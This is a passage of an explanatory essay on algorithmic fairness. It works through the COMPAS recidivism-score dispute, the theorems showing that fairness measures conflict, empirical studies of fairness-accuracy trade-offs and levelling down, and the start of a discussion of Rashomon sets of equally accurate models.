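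Liu and colleagues point out that many organisations without a model use fixed priority categories rather than individual judgement. The categories for US housing vouchers mix considerations such as health needs, ties to the local community and older ideas about who deserves help. Such rules can be as arbitrary as a badly chosen target, and an organisation may never have tested them.

A fair test therefore compares decisions made with the model to decisions made without it. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran this comparison with a judge who saw a pretrial risk score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu warn that this design can understate how much the score would change decisions if the court used it in every case, because a judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently may disregard a score that is available for only half of them. They suggest that experimenters also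 vary how often different judges see the scores.

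## Why can a model not satisfy every measure of fairness at once?

Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a risk score called COMPAS when deciding whether to release or detain defendants before trial. The score, developed by the company Northpointe, rates a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe disputed this and published figures on which it looked fair. Both sets of figures were correct, and researchers soon proved that no realistic score could have looked fair on both measures.

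### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to court records. They counted defendants who were arrested again within two years as reoffenders and treated any score above 4 as a flag. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

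| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| With a new arrest | 1,901 | 966 |
| Flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy (narrow) | 64% | 67% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Recall | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they had a new arrest. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. Black defendants were therefore more likely than White defendants to get a mistakenly high score and less likely to get a mistakenly low one.

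Northpointe judged fairness by how often flagged defendants were arrested again, because a judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how likely a new arrest is. The rates were similar for both groups, at 63% and 59%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed from the same data that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated by race, meaning that defendants with the same score were arrested again at about the same rate in each group.

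The disagreement results from the choice of denominator. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, who made up 45% of the Black defendants with no new arrest and 37% of all the Black defendants it flagged. It wrongly flagged 349 White defendants, who made up 23% of the White defendants with no new arrest and 41% of all the White defendants it flagged. The error rate for Black defendants is therefore much higher than for White defendants with the first denominator and slightly lower with the second.

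These numbers are approximate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the two-year datasets that ProPublica built. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants with no new arrest may well have reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from the other, comparing the groups may be misleading. The conflict between the two tests would remain even with perfect data.

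### Where the gap comes from

Chouldechova showed that the false positive rate follows from three other numbers. Take a group with base rate *p*:

1. The model correctly flags a share *p* × recall of the whole group.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. With a precision of 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones.
3. Wrong flags therefore make up *p* × recall × (1 − precision) / precision of the group.
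4. The false positive rate compares those wrong flags with the people who do not have the outcome, who make up 1 − *p* of the group.

Dividing the third quantity by 1 − *p* gives

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall.

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people have the outcome and the model correctly flags 350 of them. At that precision it must also wrongly flag about 233 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 47%. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so the model correctly flags 210 of 300 people and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 20%. People without the outcome are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though precision and recall are the same in both.

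The developer cannot control the base rate, *p*, in each group. If base rates differ, a model with equal precision and equal recall across groups must have unequal false positive rates, unless it produces no false positives.

The same formula helps explain the COMPAS figures. It gives false positive rates of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45% for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23% for White defendants. If COMPAS had had the same precision and recall for Black defendants as for White defendants, their false positive rate would still have been 38%. So the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates, and most of the rest comes from the higher recall for Black defendants.

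Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates, but Chouldechova calculates that doing so with equal precision would have meant missing around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, up from 28%. She suggests that letting precision differ may sometimes be better, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's formula applies to flags, which depend on a threshold. A developer might hope to escape the problem by reporting probabilities and leaving the threshold to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not work. They considered three conditions:

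- Calibration within groups: the scores are calibrated for each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, giving 100% to everyone who has the outcome and 0% to everyone else.

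The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of people without it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The two balance conditions require *x*, the average score of people without the outcome, and *y*, the average score of people with it, to be the same in both groups. When the base rates differ, the groups have different lines, which cross only at perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. For any other value of *y*, *x* must differ between the groups. For example, if the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3 and people with the outcome have an average score of 60% in both groups, people without it must average 40% in the first group and 17% in the second.

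The proof applies whether the scores come from a judge or a neural network, and it covers models that use race as an input. It also shows why demographic parity conflicts with calibration. Calibrated scores average out to each group's base rate, so groups with different base rates have different average scores. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves similar results for measures based on how much each group benefits from a scarce resource, rather than on error rates.

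### Do unequal error rates show unfair treatment?

If a model has to fail some measures of fairness, it matters whether failing one means that someone has been wronged. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are weak evidence that someone has been. They favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone.

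Applying the same risk threshold to everyone can produce unequal error rates. Suppose everyone has either a 10% or a 50% risk of reoffending, the model predicts each person's risk correctly, and a court detains everyone above 25%. Group A has 500 people at each level of risk. Group B has 200 people at 50% and 800 at 10%. Half of the people detained in each group would not have reoffended, so precision is equal. But the false positive rate is 250 / 700 = 36% in group A and 100 / 820 = 12% in group B. The court has treated people with the same risk identically, and the gap arises only because more members of group A are at high risk.

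Forcing the rates to be equal means treating people with the same risk differently. In the Broward data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one more violent crime, which implies detaining anyone whose risk is at least 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates uses thresholds of 17% and 31%. They assign the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but this looks like a slip, because their argument requires the lower threshold for White defendants. On that reading, a court would detain a White defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. This would also harm Black communities if the victims of violent crime mostly come from the offender's own community.

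A developer can also equalise false positive rates by making a model worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel did this by averaging the risk estimates of high-risk and low-risk Black defendants. The rates became equal, but the AUC for Black defendants fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Changes in policing can shift the false positive rate too. Suppose a court detains 100 of 400 people who would not reoffend, a rate of 25%. Police then start arresting people for minor drug offences, and the court releases 100 of these low-risk arrestees, none of whom reoffends. The rate falls to 20%, although nobody is better off and 100 more people have been arrested.

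They also criticise calibration, the test that COMPAS passed. A bank could score applicants only by postcode and ignore their incomes and credit histories. If Black and White applicants within each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank could still use the scores to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates, much as banks once did through the illegal practice of redlining.

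COMPAS was not calibrated by sex, either. Women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Leaving sex out of a model can therefore make it harsher on women. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in the Loomis case.

### When error rates matter

The case for comparing error rates is strongest when a flag brings a penalty. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum term and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is

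(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

If the two terms differ by a year, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two and a half months longer on average than White defendants who would not. This gap remains even though the score was equally precise for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that people who do not have the outcome have done nothing to deserve their group's higher scores.

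Differences in criminal history explain only part of the COMPAS gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

Recall matters more when the model flags people for help, such as hospital patients who may need extra care. US federal courts use a different risk score to direct support to people under supervision after conviction, and Chouldechova excludes such uses from her argument about penalties. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing.

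Corbett-Davies and Goel are right that a gap in error rates does not prove that a court applied different standards. But their preferred policy assumes that risk estimates are accurate and that a mistake does the same harm whoever it affects. They accept that either assumption can fail. Police may arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same minor offence, and a model trained on those arrests would then overstate one group's risk. Detention may also do more social harm in one community than in another, which could justify different thresholds. A large gap in error rates is a good reason to check both assumptions.

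### How close can a model get?

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few institutions need. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted differences between groups shrink towards zero. This result does not establish how far the data can be from those conditions when the permitted differences are as large as someone might accept in practice.

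Bell and colleagues found quite a lot. They first looked at models whose false positive rate, false negative rate (1 − recall) and accuracy each differ between two groups by no more than a margin γ. If the base rates differ by *d*, the share of all possible combinations of the two error rates that meet this standard is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²,

provided *d* is at least 2γ. With base rates 20 points apart, a 5-point margin admits 75% of combinations and a 1-point margin admits 19%. Many of these combinations describe useless models, so the percentages measure how tight the constraint is and not how easily a developer can find a good model.

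They then replaced accuracy with precision and searched five real datasets for sets of people a model could select while keeping all three measures close to equal. Only three of the 32 combinations of dataset, outcome and group had no solution. The level of the base rates mattered as well as the gap between them, and solutions were easier to find when the rates were near 50%. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, the search found no solution. For a US dataset on travel times, with a slightly larger gap between racial groups but base rates between 49% and 69%, it found solutions for selections of 5% to 55% of the people.

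The search used the actual outcomes, which no model has when it makes predictions. It shows that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model to find them. Dividing people into smaller groups, such as by race and sex together, tends to widen the gaps in base rates and leave fewer solutions.

At the base rates in ProPublica's COMPAS data, a score could keep the gaps between Black and White defendants to about five points on three measures at once. Precision could be 64% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, recall 50% and 55%, and false positive rates about 30% and 25%. But recall for Black defendants would be far below COMPAS's actual 72%, so more of those who went on to have a new arrest would get a low score. The remaining gap in false positive rates would also affect many people. If each group had 10,000 members who would not reoffend,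 the court would wrongly flag about 500 more Black defendants than White defendants.

### Can a model pass every comparison and still be unjustified?

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the whole debate is too narrow. He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed is controversial whatever their race. He cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people who warrant it. If that is right, detention based on these tools would remain unjustified even if their error rates were equal across races.

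Hiring software raises the same problem. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score. A tool that picked applicants at random would have equal selection rates, recall and false positive rates across groups, apart from chance. It would pass most bias audits but give the employer no information about which applicants would do the job well.

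Narayanan also argues that we can learn little from a model's statistics about what happens to people. After Kentucky introduced risk assessments, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this disparity, which arose because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups.

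Narayanan argues persuasively that comparing groups cannot establish that a decision is justified, but comparisons can still reveal problems. The Kentucky finding came from comparing groups on judges' decisions instead of scores. Narayanan regards error-rate gaps as useful diagnostics, not constraints a model must satisfy, and he lists cases in which finding a disparity led to a change. Amazon scrapped a CV screener that was biased by gender, and UK police altered a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas. A justified practice can also treat one group worse than another, as the care-management programmes in the Obermeyer study did. An evaluator therefore needs to ask whether the practice is justified, then compare groups on the decisions people receive as well as on the model's scores.

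### Choosing a measure

Almost any model passes some measures of fairness and fails others, so a developer or critic who picks the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that supports their case. Whoever chooses the measure therefore needs a reason they could have given before seeing the results.

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) shows that a fairness measure chosen to help a group can harm it. The paper follows a published decision tree for a bank that wants to help an underprivileged group get credit. The tree leads to demographic parity, which here means approving loans at equal rates across groups. This can mean giving the underprivileged group more loans it cannot repay, and the defaults then leave its members worse off. A bank worried about this would do better to compare how often it approves people in each group who would default.

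Buijsman's proposal draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they most benefit the worst-off. An evaluator would identify the most vulnerable group and choose the fairness measure that makes the biggest difference to that group. People who reject Rawls need not accept the answer, but they can see the reasoning and say where they disagree.

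An evaluator might compare false positive rates for a detention score and recall for a tutoring programme. In either case, the evaluator also has to say which groups to compare, how large a gap is tolerable, and why the recorded outcome is a good enough stand-in for what matters. Until the evaluator makes those choices, nobody can say how much accuracy the model would lose by being made fair, because equalising false positive rates and equalising selection rates require different changes to the model and generally reduce accuracy by different amounts.

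## Does making a model fairer make it less accurate?

A developer who already has the most accurate model available can't improve accuracy by adding a fairness requirement, because the requirement can only narrow the choice of models. If the most accurate model already meets the requirement, accuracy stays the same. Otherwise, accuracy usually falls, though perhaps only slightly.

The argument is sound, but it assumes that the developer uses the same records, target and family of models before and after making the model fairer. It also doesn't show how much accuracy the model will lose. Researchers have measured losses from almost nothing to 16 percentage points, and in some settings accuracy and fairness improved together.

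### Detention in Broward County

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimated this tradeoff for pretrial detention. As in the loan example, a court that weighs only violent crime against the cost of detention does best with a single risk threshold for everyone.

Now suppose the court must detain the same share of each group, a requirement called demographic parity. Within each group, it should still detain the riskiest people, because swapping a low-risk detainee for a higher-risk person from the same group prevents more crime without changing the group's detention rate. The best policy is therefore to set a separate risk threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that this is also true when the groups must have equal false positive rates. Unless the thresholds are the same, the court will detain some people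 in one group who are less risky than people it releases in the other.

The study measured the loss using ProPublica's records on 3,377 Black and White defendants in Broward County, counting new arrests for violent crime within two years. Its own risk model, trained without race as an input, had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. Each rule it compared would detain 30% of defendants.

| Fairness rule | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
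|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

These increases are relative, so 9% means 109 violent crimes where there would have been 100.

The single threshold also had a drawback, since it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among people with no new arrest for violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, observe that researchers usually describe how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer and rarely how much fairness is lost by making it more accurate, although the same curve shows both. They name the Broward study as an exception. The usual description treats the most accurate model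 as the default, so that only the choice to make a model fairer seems to need justification.

### Where the cost comes from

A smaller example shows what determines the size of the loss. A county has 60 places on a support programme and a model that correctly estimates each person's probability of needing a place.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at higher risk | 50 at 0.8 | 10 at 0.8 |
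| People at lower risk | 100 at 0.2 | 80 at 0.4 |
| People in need | 60 | 40 |
| In need and reached, ranking by risk | 40 (67%) | 8 (20%) |
| In need and reached, equal recall | 24 (40%) | 16 (40%) |

If the county ranks everyone by risk, it fills its places with the 60 people at 0.8 and reaches 48 people in need. Recall is 67% in group A and 20% in group B. To equalise recall, the county can take 20 places from people in group A with a risk of 0.8 and give them to people in group B with a risk of 0.4. Recall is then 40% in both groups, but the programme reaches only 40 people in need, and its precision falls from 80% to 67%. The loss is

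places moved × gap in risk = 20 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 8 people.

The gap in risk between the people who lose places and the people who gain them can matter more than the number of places moved. Suppose the 80 people in group B had a risk of 0.7 instead of 0.4. Equalising recall would then take slightly more moves, about 22. But each move would take a place from someone with an 80% chance of needing help and give it to someone with a 70% chance, so the programme would reach only about two fewer people in need.

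### Three studies with different answers

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) studies four real versions of this problem, three of them in work with government agencies. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect for safety violations. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to drop out. The fourth case uses public data from DonorsChoose, a US charity that helps teachers raise money for their classrooms.

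In each case, the researchers gave the groups separate thresholds that equalised recall without changing the number of places. They chose the thresholds using records from one period and tested them on a later one, as an agency would have to do. Before the correction, recall in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador between students who were old for their school year and other students was as high as 250%. The correction greatly reduced these gaps, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases. One point is five people out of 500 in Johnson County, or 100 students out of 10,000 in El Salvador.

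Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy was small because these programmes had few places. Near the top of a ranking, many people on both sides of the cut-off have the predicted outcome, so an agency can remove a disparity with small changes to the thresholds. The El Salvador programme selected about 3% of students, whereas 30% of defendants were detained in the Broward study. This fits the 60-place example, but it remains a hypothesis. When the researchers varied the number of places in Johnson County, the correction had almost no effect on precision at any number they tried.

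Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found that accuracy and fairness usually improved together in US property taxes. Counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value. If estimates are too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones, owners of cheap homes pay more than their share. The researchers studied 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 95% of counties, and found this pattern in 98% of those counties.

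They then built two simulated models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three facts about each property and the other using up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In a second experiment, they added public Census data about neighbourhoods to counties' existing assessments. This changed both measures significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those 238 (96%).

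Suppose one house is worth $100,000 and another $300,000, but they look identical in the county's records, so the assessor values both at $200,000. The owner of the cheaper house pays twice the correct tax. Any new fact that distinguishes the houses makes both estimates more accurate and the tax fairer.

Even in property assessment, greater accuracy doesn't always make the result fairer. Between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes in Cook County, Illinois, appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually corrects an estimate that was too high. If most of the corrections go to expensive homes, the assessments become more accurate on average while the tax becomes less fair.

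In the third study, the loss of accuracy on a single dataset varied widely with the type of model. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one correction method in eight domains, including criminal justice, lending and healthcare. The method sets separate thresholds for each group without changing the trained model. On records of 18,692 US law students, it cut the gap between racial groups in predicted bar-exam passes by 96% to 97% for all three types of model tested. Narrow accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point for one model, 14.8 for another and 15.9 for the third.

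Those figures combine the effects of the fairness requirement and a change in objective. The original models used a standard threshold, but the correction chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives people with and without the outcome equal weight as groups, even when one group is much smaller. That change alone can lower narrow accuracy. Narla did not run a third version of each model with the new objective and no fairness requirement, which would have separated the two effects. The safest conclusion is that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model and on how the developer corrects it.

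### Room for improvement

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Broward study compared the best rule with and without a fairness requirement, using the same risk estimates for both. The property-tax study added information to models that were well short of the Pareto frontier, so a better model could be both more accurate and fairer. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common in counties that already assess property about as well as their data allow.

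Better models are not automatically fairer. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Alcarva measured fairness by dividing a disadvantaged group's selection rate by the comparison group's, so 1 means demographic parity.

| | AUC | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|
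| Simple model (logistic regression) | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model trained to hide group membership | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The neural network was more accurate than the simple model but had a wider disparity. The last model was less accurate than the neural network, but it was more accurate than the simple model and had a smaller disparity. Whether the fairer model is less accurate therefore depends on which model it replaces. A lender that already uses the neural network would lose accuracy by switching to it, while one that uses the simple model would gain accuracy.

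Developers may also find a fairer model that is just as accurate, so they should look for one before accepting that fairness reduces accuracy.

### Records that are wrong about one group

Accuracy in these studies means agreement with recorded outcomes. If the records are biased against a group, a model that corrects the bias will seem to make mistakes. Cooper and Abrams give the example of redlining. A model trained on records that mark qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters would repeat the error and would score well on test records containing the same error.

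Suppose two groups of 100 job applicants each include 50 qualified people, but past managers wrongly recorded 20 of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. One model reproduces the managers' records exactly, and another identifies everyone who is actually qualified.

| | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against true qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the records | 100% | 90% |
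| Model that finds the qualified people | 90% | 100% |

An employer with only the records would conclude that selecting equal numbers from each group lowers accuracy by ten points, when it actually raises accuracy by ten.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea in simulations, because real datasets rarely include the unbiased outcomes. In one experiment they treated the COMPAS arrest records as the truth and adjusted the test data so that both groups had the same rate of new arrests. They then added bias to a copy of the records and trained models on that copy. The fairer models tended to be less accurate when measured against the biased records, but they were more accurate when measured against the original ones.

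The result depends on the assumption that the groups really have equal rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the actual difference between the groups in the COMPAS data, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy at low levels of added bias, even when measured against the unbiased records. It improved accuracy only once they had added enough bias. They say that their conclusions do not apply where their assumptions fail.

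A developer therefore can't explain away a lower score by saying that the records must be biased. The developer needs independent evidence of bias, such as the illness data that showed the algorithm in the Obermeyer study was predicting the wrong target. For Broward County, the evidence is incomplete. Arrests are an imperfect record of crime, so the 9% estimate could be too high or too low.

The type of error in the data matters too. A training sample can misrepresent a group even if every record is correct, because of how people entered the sample. Wick and colleagues found that, with such samples, two of the three fairness methods they tested overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. One of these was reweighing, which gives some combinations of group and outcome more influence during training. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined the experiments and concluded instead that reweighing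 does address unrepresentative samples, but not biased outcomes. Neither paper supports using reweighing without first checking what kind of error the data contain.

### Too few records

Even with perfect records, a developer has only a limited number of them. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* considers a lender that must use one model for two groups and wants to minimise

λ × (error in the first group) + (1 − λ) × (error in the second group).

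The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the lender counts each group's errors. With unlimited data, the lender could find the best model for the chosen weight. With only a sample, the lender gets a worse model, and the two groups may not be affected equally. One group's error can rise while the other's falls, as if the lender had chosen a different weight. The guaranteed limit on the gap between this model and the best one shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of each group's sample size, so halving the limit takes about four times as many records from each group.

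The paper also shows which group's records to collect, assuming a linear model. If features such as income predict default similarly for both groups, the lender should collect more records from the group that has more weight in the lender's objective and more varied features. If the features predict default very differently for each group, it should collect similar numbers from both. Cooper and Abrams object to treating extra data collection as an obviously reasonable fix when the people whose data would be collected are already marginalised.

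Small groups can also make a correction look much better or worse than it is. Narla's test set for COMPAS included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one model, the largest gap in error rates between any two groups was 1.00, the worst possible value. Without the groups of fewer than 30 people, it was 0.30. Across all domains, the correction reduced the selection gap in 9 of 14 cases where that gap had been large, but in 13 of 14 when Narla left out these groups.

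Another problem arises when developers choose thresholds on the records they used to train the model. On a dataset of 395 students, one of Narla's models had memorised its training records. Thresholds chosen on those records increased the selection gap between boys and girls from 0.24 to 0.36. Thresholds chosen on separate records reduced it to 0.01. A researcher who saw only the first result might blame the fairness requirement for a mistake in how the developer applied it.

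### Levelling down

Recall can be equal across groups and still be low. In the 60-place example, the county could give group A only 15 places, keep group B's ten and leave 35 empty. Recall would be 20% in both groups, but the programme would reach 20 people in need instead of 48, with no gain for group B.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among White patients. The clinic can flag more Black patients whose results are uncertain. This catches more cancers but requires extra scans, which is worthwhile because a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary scan. At some point, the clinic decides that catching any more would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the clinic can still reach equality by missing more cancers among White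 patients, which doesn't help Black patients. The paper calls this levelling down.

Software can lower recall in the group where it was higher without anyone asking for it. Developers usually set the software to equalise recall and keep accuracy as high as possible. Accuracy falls least when the software changes low-confidence predictions, so it flags more of these uncertain cases in the group with lower recall and fewer in the other. Raising the first group's recall all the way to the second group's level would mean changing higher-confidence predictions, and accuracy would fall further.

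Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both examples narrowed the gap between groups by improving results for one group and worsening them for the other. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that, in image recognition, most fairness methods reduced average recall for every group. Reports often give only the gap, so readers can't tell which groups gained or lost.

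Narla's results for the US lender Lending Club show how misleading this can be. One model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After the correction the ratio was 0.97, almost perfect parity. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%, although only 20% actually defaulted. If the lender refused everyone flagged, it would refuse low-income and high-income borrowers at about the same rate, but low-income borrowers would get far fewer loans than before. The change of objective probably accounts for part of the increase in predicted defaults as well.

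Some philosophers answer the objection by arguing that equality is good in itself, so levelling down makes things better in one respect even if it helps nobody. But most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can accept this and still think levelling down makes things worse overall.

A better reply to the objection is that when places are limited, one group can gain only if another loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and give the example of US college sport, where men's teams have historically received much more money than women's. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team at the level of the best-funded men's teams, so equality requires some cuts. Moving 20 places to group B is similar, because group B gains from it. The objection does apply to the 35 empty places, because nobody benefits from that loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat cancer detection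 as something a clinic can improve for one group without making it worse for another. That is true if the clinic can add scans, but a health authority with a fixed number of scans is like the county with its limited places, and can give more to one group only by giving fewer to another.

Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licences to everyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly make a model worse for the majority, so that a company would have to fix it for the minority before selling it. They add that this needs a deliberate reason, whereas software usually levels down by default, without anyone noticing. A developer with that much influence could also refuse to release the model.

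Their alternative is to set a minimum for each group, such as a recall of at least 67%, instead of requiring equality. The county could keep group A's places as they are and add 47 for group B. The programme would reach about 67 people in need, more than under any of the other options, but about 28 of the extra places would go to people who didn't need them. The county would also have to pay for the extra places, and if it can't, it has to choose between the groups again.

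### When to expect a real cost

Fairness is likely to reduce accuracy, in a way that better methods won't remove, when most of the following are true:

- The model already makes nearly the best possible use of the available data, and the developer cannot get better data.
- The recorded outcome is a good measure of what matters and is about equally reliable for each group.
- Meeting the fairness requirement means changing many decisions, as demographic parity does when groups have very different base rates.
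- The people who would gain places have much lower risk than those who would lose them.
- The features predict the outcome much better for one group than for another.

The last condition is plausible in lending. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* cites a 2021 study by Blattner and Nelson, who found that credit scores are noisier predictors of default for historically underserved groups. A lender then has trouble identifying which members of those groups would repay, so equalising recall means accepting more mistakes about them. Better information about these applicants could improve both accuracy and fairness.

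Fairness can require a trade-off even when groups have equal base rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk but gave one of them more people at very high risk. A single detention threshold produced a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate in that group, so removing either difference would have reduced public safety.

Before changing anything, an agency can estimate how much accuracy its own programme would lose. Using records left out of training, it can count how many places would move under equal recall, then compare how often the people losing places and the people gaining them had the outcome. If 60% of those losing places and 55% of those gaining them had it, moving 100 places would mean reaching about five fewer people in need.

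## If many models are equally accurate, how should one be chosen?

Developers who compare several ways of building a model often find that the best few are about equally accurate. These models may still approve different people, rely on different features and treat groups differently. The developer can choose among them by another criterion or keep whichever came first.

### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains every model that comes close enough to the best one:

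R = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}.

*F* is the class of models the developer will consider, such as all decision trees with at most ten end points, and *f* is any model in that class. L(f) is the model's error, such as the share of its predictions that are wrong. The best model in the class is *f**, and ε is the margin within which the developer treats models as equally good. If the best model is wrong 26% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set of equally good models contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 27% of the time.

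The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect in 2001 after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019), Breiman was worried about explanations. If several models fit the data equally well but suggest different accounts of how the outcomes arise, nobody can tell which is right. Marx and colleagues were more concerned with cases where the models also make conflicting predictions about people.

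"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" gives an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features. Each of the four possible combinations of features has 25 people, and the people with exactly one of the two features have the outcome. A linear model, which adds up weighted features, can be right about at most three of the four combinations. Four different linear models achieve this, each wrong about a different combination. All four are 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same prediction from all four.

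Less accurate models can disagree with each other about more people. When there are only two possible predictions, two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. The share of people they disagree about therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree about at most 10% of people, but two that are each wrong 33% of the time can disagree about up to 66%. Models that predict new arrests often have error rates of about 33%.

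### Seven models of the same borrowers

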